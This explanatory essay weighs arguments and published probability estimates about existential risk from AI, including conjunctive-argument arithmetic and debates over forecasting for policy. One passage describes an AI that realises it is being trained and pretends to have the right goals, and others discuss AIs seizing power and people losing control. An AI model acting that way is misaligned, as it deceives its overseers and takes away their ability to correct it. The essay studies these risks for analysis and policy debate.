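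In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that the gap between an AI's values and human values might be too small to matter. People's values differ, and even one person might end up with different values after enough thought. "Human values" therefore covers a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would not necessarily be worse to have in charge than another human.

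Grace is replying partly to Yudkowsky, who argued that leaving one thing out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, an AI might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs rarely does. She expects trained AIs to make many small errors and few huge ones.

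For example, an AI might have to get only five separate things right to keep people alive, but 20 or 100 to bring about a really good future.

| Things the AI must get right | If each is a coin toss | If each is 95% likely | If each is 99% likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 37% |

The numbers are made up, but training clearly changes the answer far more than any argument about counting could. In the table, imperfect training also appears to be a bigger threat to a very good future than to survival.

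However, the table assumes that an AI's errors are independent. Grace points out that an AI might understand that it is being trained and pretend to have the right goals. It could then be wrong about everything at once, and the coin-toss column would describe it better, however well it seemed to do in training. We can't infer from the tests of Mythos 5 how often a superintelligence would be pretending.

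Grace also points out that the usual argument about AI implies that companies should have destroyed the world, since they pursue goals that differ from what people want and can do far more than any one person. One reply is that companies consist of people and need customers, but Grace answers that the argument about AI should then include this point. *Gradual Disempowerment* does include it, so her objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues than against the argument she had in mind.

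In 2022, Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### How quickly a long argument loses its force

Cowen mocks nine-part arguments that depend on eight new concepts. He has a point, because a chain of reasoning is right only if every step is. Suppose an argument has four premises, and each has a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%, so someone who is fairly sure of every step should be much less sure of the whole argument.

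One pessimist has used this arithmetic against economists. If a model of a world with AGI needs ten assumptions, such as secure property rights, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. But the same calculation also works against pessimists. If each of the six claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 5%.

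These sums can mislead, because a story can be wrong in places and still have the right ending. The critic of economists has in mind assumptions so important that getting one wrong would reverse the conclusion. If so, getting two wrong would reverse it twice and bring back the original answer. With ten assumptions that each have a 40% chance of being wrong, the chance of an even number of errors is:

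(1 + 0.2¹⁰) ÷ 2 = 50.000005%

On these assumptions, the economists' conclusion would be right half the time rather than 0.6% of the time. A long chain of doubtful assumptions therefore leaves us not knowing whether the conclusion is true, and doesn't support the opposite view. This is a fair criticism of confident economists, and equally of anyone who treats a flaw in the pessimist's argument as evidence that people will be safe.

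The pessimist's conclusion could also come true by a different route. AIs might seize power, people might hand it over, or institutions might drift. If each of these three routes had an independent 6% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 17%.

Premises are rarely independent. If competition turns out not to force owners to stop supervising their AIs, it probably won't force them to neglect people. Four premises that each have a 50% chance of being true would all be true about 6% of the time if they were independent, but half the time if they were always true or false together. People who assign a probability to each step of an argument and multiply them can easily forget this and get an answer that is far too low.

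Bates points out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that we are also unsure about the numbers themselves. Suppose each of four steps is either 10% or 90% likely, and we have no idea which. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is still 6%. But there are 16 possible combinations, and in 11 of them the true risk is under 1%. In one it is 66%, and that case alone accounts for about two thirds of the average. Using this kind of reasoning, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6% and thinks it more likely than not that the true figure is below 3%.

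Someone who has to decide now and can't tell which of the 16 worlds is real still faces a 6% chance of disaster, so the spread doesn't make the danger smaller for them. The spread is mainly a reason to do more research, since settling just one or two of the steps would change the estimate a lot.

### When one protection is enough

Once people have lost control, the arithmetic of long arguments starts to favour the optimist. The pessimist then has to show that every protection fails, while the optimist needs only one that holds. Suppose need and power have gone, and concern and shared rules each have a 20% chance of protecting people. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is:

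1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

If they stand or fall together, the chance is only 20%. If they never both hold, it is 40%.

There are reasons to expect each of these patterns. Badly trained AIs might neither care about people nor respect their rights, so both protections would fail together. But rivalry between AIs makes each protection more likely where the other is less likely. AIs of similar strength have the most need for shared rules and the fewest resources to spare for kindness, while a single AI with no rivals has resources to spare for kindness but doesn't need rules. So if 20% is anywhere near right for each protection, the true figure could be a little above 36%, but nobody knows whether that estimate is close.

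The overall risk is the probability that people lose control multiplied by the probability that nothing then protects them. If the first is 50%, the overall risk is 32% when the protections are independent and 40% when they all hold or all fail. The dispute about institutions concerns only the second probability, so someone who is confident that people will keep control could still agree with the pessimist about what would happen if they didn't.

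### What experts and forecasters estimate

Published estimates nearly always combine the chance that people will lose control with the chance that things will then go badly, and they cover very different events. Duvenaud, one of the pessimists, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. If that could happen only after people had lost control, his estimate implies that each of the two chances is at least 70%.

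Duvenaud was less sure about how it would happen. He admitted that people might keep a small income from the machine economy forever and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. It is not clear whether he would count that outcome as doom.

The best-known large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it included four versions of a question about extinction or a similar outcome. The median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other three. The 10% version covered only extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than the same outcome caused by AI for any reason. Different people answered the different versions, but the gap still suggests that many had no settled view. Critics also complain that the survey treated AI researchers as experts on the fate of humanity,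 which they don't study.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and asked them to try to persuade one another. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers report that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give these figures in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

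The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer panel's forecasts of a much milder outcome, an event caused by AI with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and superforecasters gave it 70%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He considered current models low-risk.

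| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5–10% |
| Alexander | 2023 | AI causes extinction | 33% |
| Duvenaud | 2025 | Loss of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70–80% |
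| 59 attendees of an event at which existential risk was a topic | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | May–June 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | over 10% |

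The figures for groups are medians. Duvenaud's estimate is about 200 times the lowest one, but some of that gap exists because the estimates are for different events. A single airliner crash can kill 50 people, so superforecasters could think an event that deadly is likely and extinction very unlikely without contradicting themselves. The estimates from 2022 are also old for a field that has changed this fast. No group was asked how people would fare if they had already lost control, which is the question the argument about institutions depends on.

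### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates like these. They contrast these estimates with those of the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI has no such record or theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor see the estimates as only feelings expressed as numbers. They argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess it can't justify to them.

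They add that a forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet showing reliably that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

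Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could check an estimate of one in a million, but that example is about very small risks and is less relevant to the choice between 5% and 75%. Their point about the missing record still applies to all the estimates. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. The 25% estimate from the February event may be an example.

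Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also cites its forecasts about Ukraine. Before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, when newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways.

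One of Hickman's examples supports her case, perhaps unintentionally, because it contains a mistake that nobody would have spotted if the sceptic in it had just said "very unlikely" instead of giving numbers. The sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure.

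Ukraine is a weaker example, because wars between neighbouring countries have happened many times. It shows that people can put useful numbers on a unique event when they know a lot about similar ones. For the world after a loss of control, such numbers are probably more useful for finding where people disagree than for setting policy directly.

### Slow institutions as a reason for calm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the main disagreement is about AI improving itself. The group expects this to begin within 2–10 years and to produce systems that can do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider out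 of reach.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now take that possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

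Slow organisational change gives people valuable time, but it leaves open what would happen if they eventually lost control. Pessimists can also reply that organisations change slowly largely because they consist of people. If competition favours organisations that rely less on people, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, change would speed up just when people most needed it to be slow. Hospitals and courts may resist this pressure for longer than trading firms, because the law protects them from faster competitors.

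### Choosing when a loss would be permanent

Uncertainty matters more when a mistake can't be undone. A government that keeps people in charge of its courts can hand them over to AI later if human control turns out to be unnecessary, but it may be unable to take them back if it hands them over and regrets it. So even someone who thinks AI rule would probably go well has a reason to wait, as long as waiting brings better evidence and doesn't mean giving up too much.

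About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, then delaying it by a year would mean losing those 60 million people. By this rough estimate, the delay would still save more people alive today than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would need to believe that the extra year could remove about a thirteenth of the danger. If the chance is only 0.38%, even removing it entirely would not justify a year's delay on these terms.

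This sum does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people, and a risk of several per cent to everyone alive is not tiny. It therefore differs from the arguments Narayanan and Kapoor rightly worry about, in which a tiny chance of losing trillions of future lives outweighs everything else, as the smallest chance of eternal happiness does in Pascal's wager. How much weight the estimate deserves still matters, and the sum leaves out deaths that a delay might cause in other ways.

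It is harder to say whether a delay would reduce the danger at all. Cowen thinks that China or somebody else would carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, formerly AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepts their advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but adds that those policies should also help if the risk is high.

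Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might need so much surveillance that people could no longer remove the governments enforcing it, and so would have lost control to other people. A delay agreed among a few countries, with a set end date, would carry less of this danger, though it would do less to stop anyone who refused to join.

Some measures make sense over a wide range of estimates. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) with people who expect superintelligence soon. Both camps agree that governments should stop AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want companies to disclose more and undergo independent audits, and they oppose letting AI improve itself unmonitored. These steps would be useful against ordinary accidents and fraud, and would also help people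 stay able to overrule the AIs that run important institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues would add measures of how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government. These measures would have to detect small changes early. The first companies and politicians to rely heavily on AI will probably benefit from it, and their success could hide the loss of influence until it was hard to reverse.
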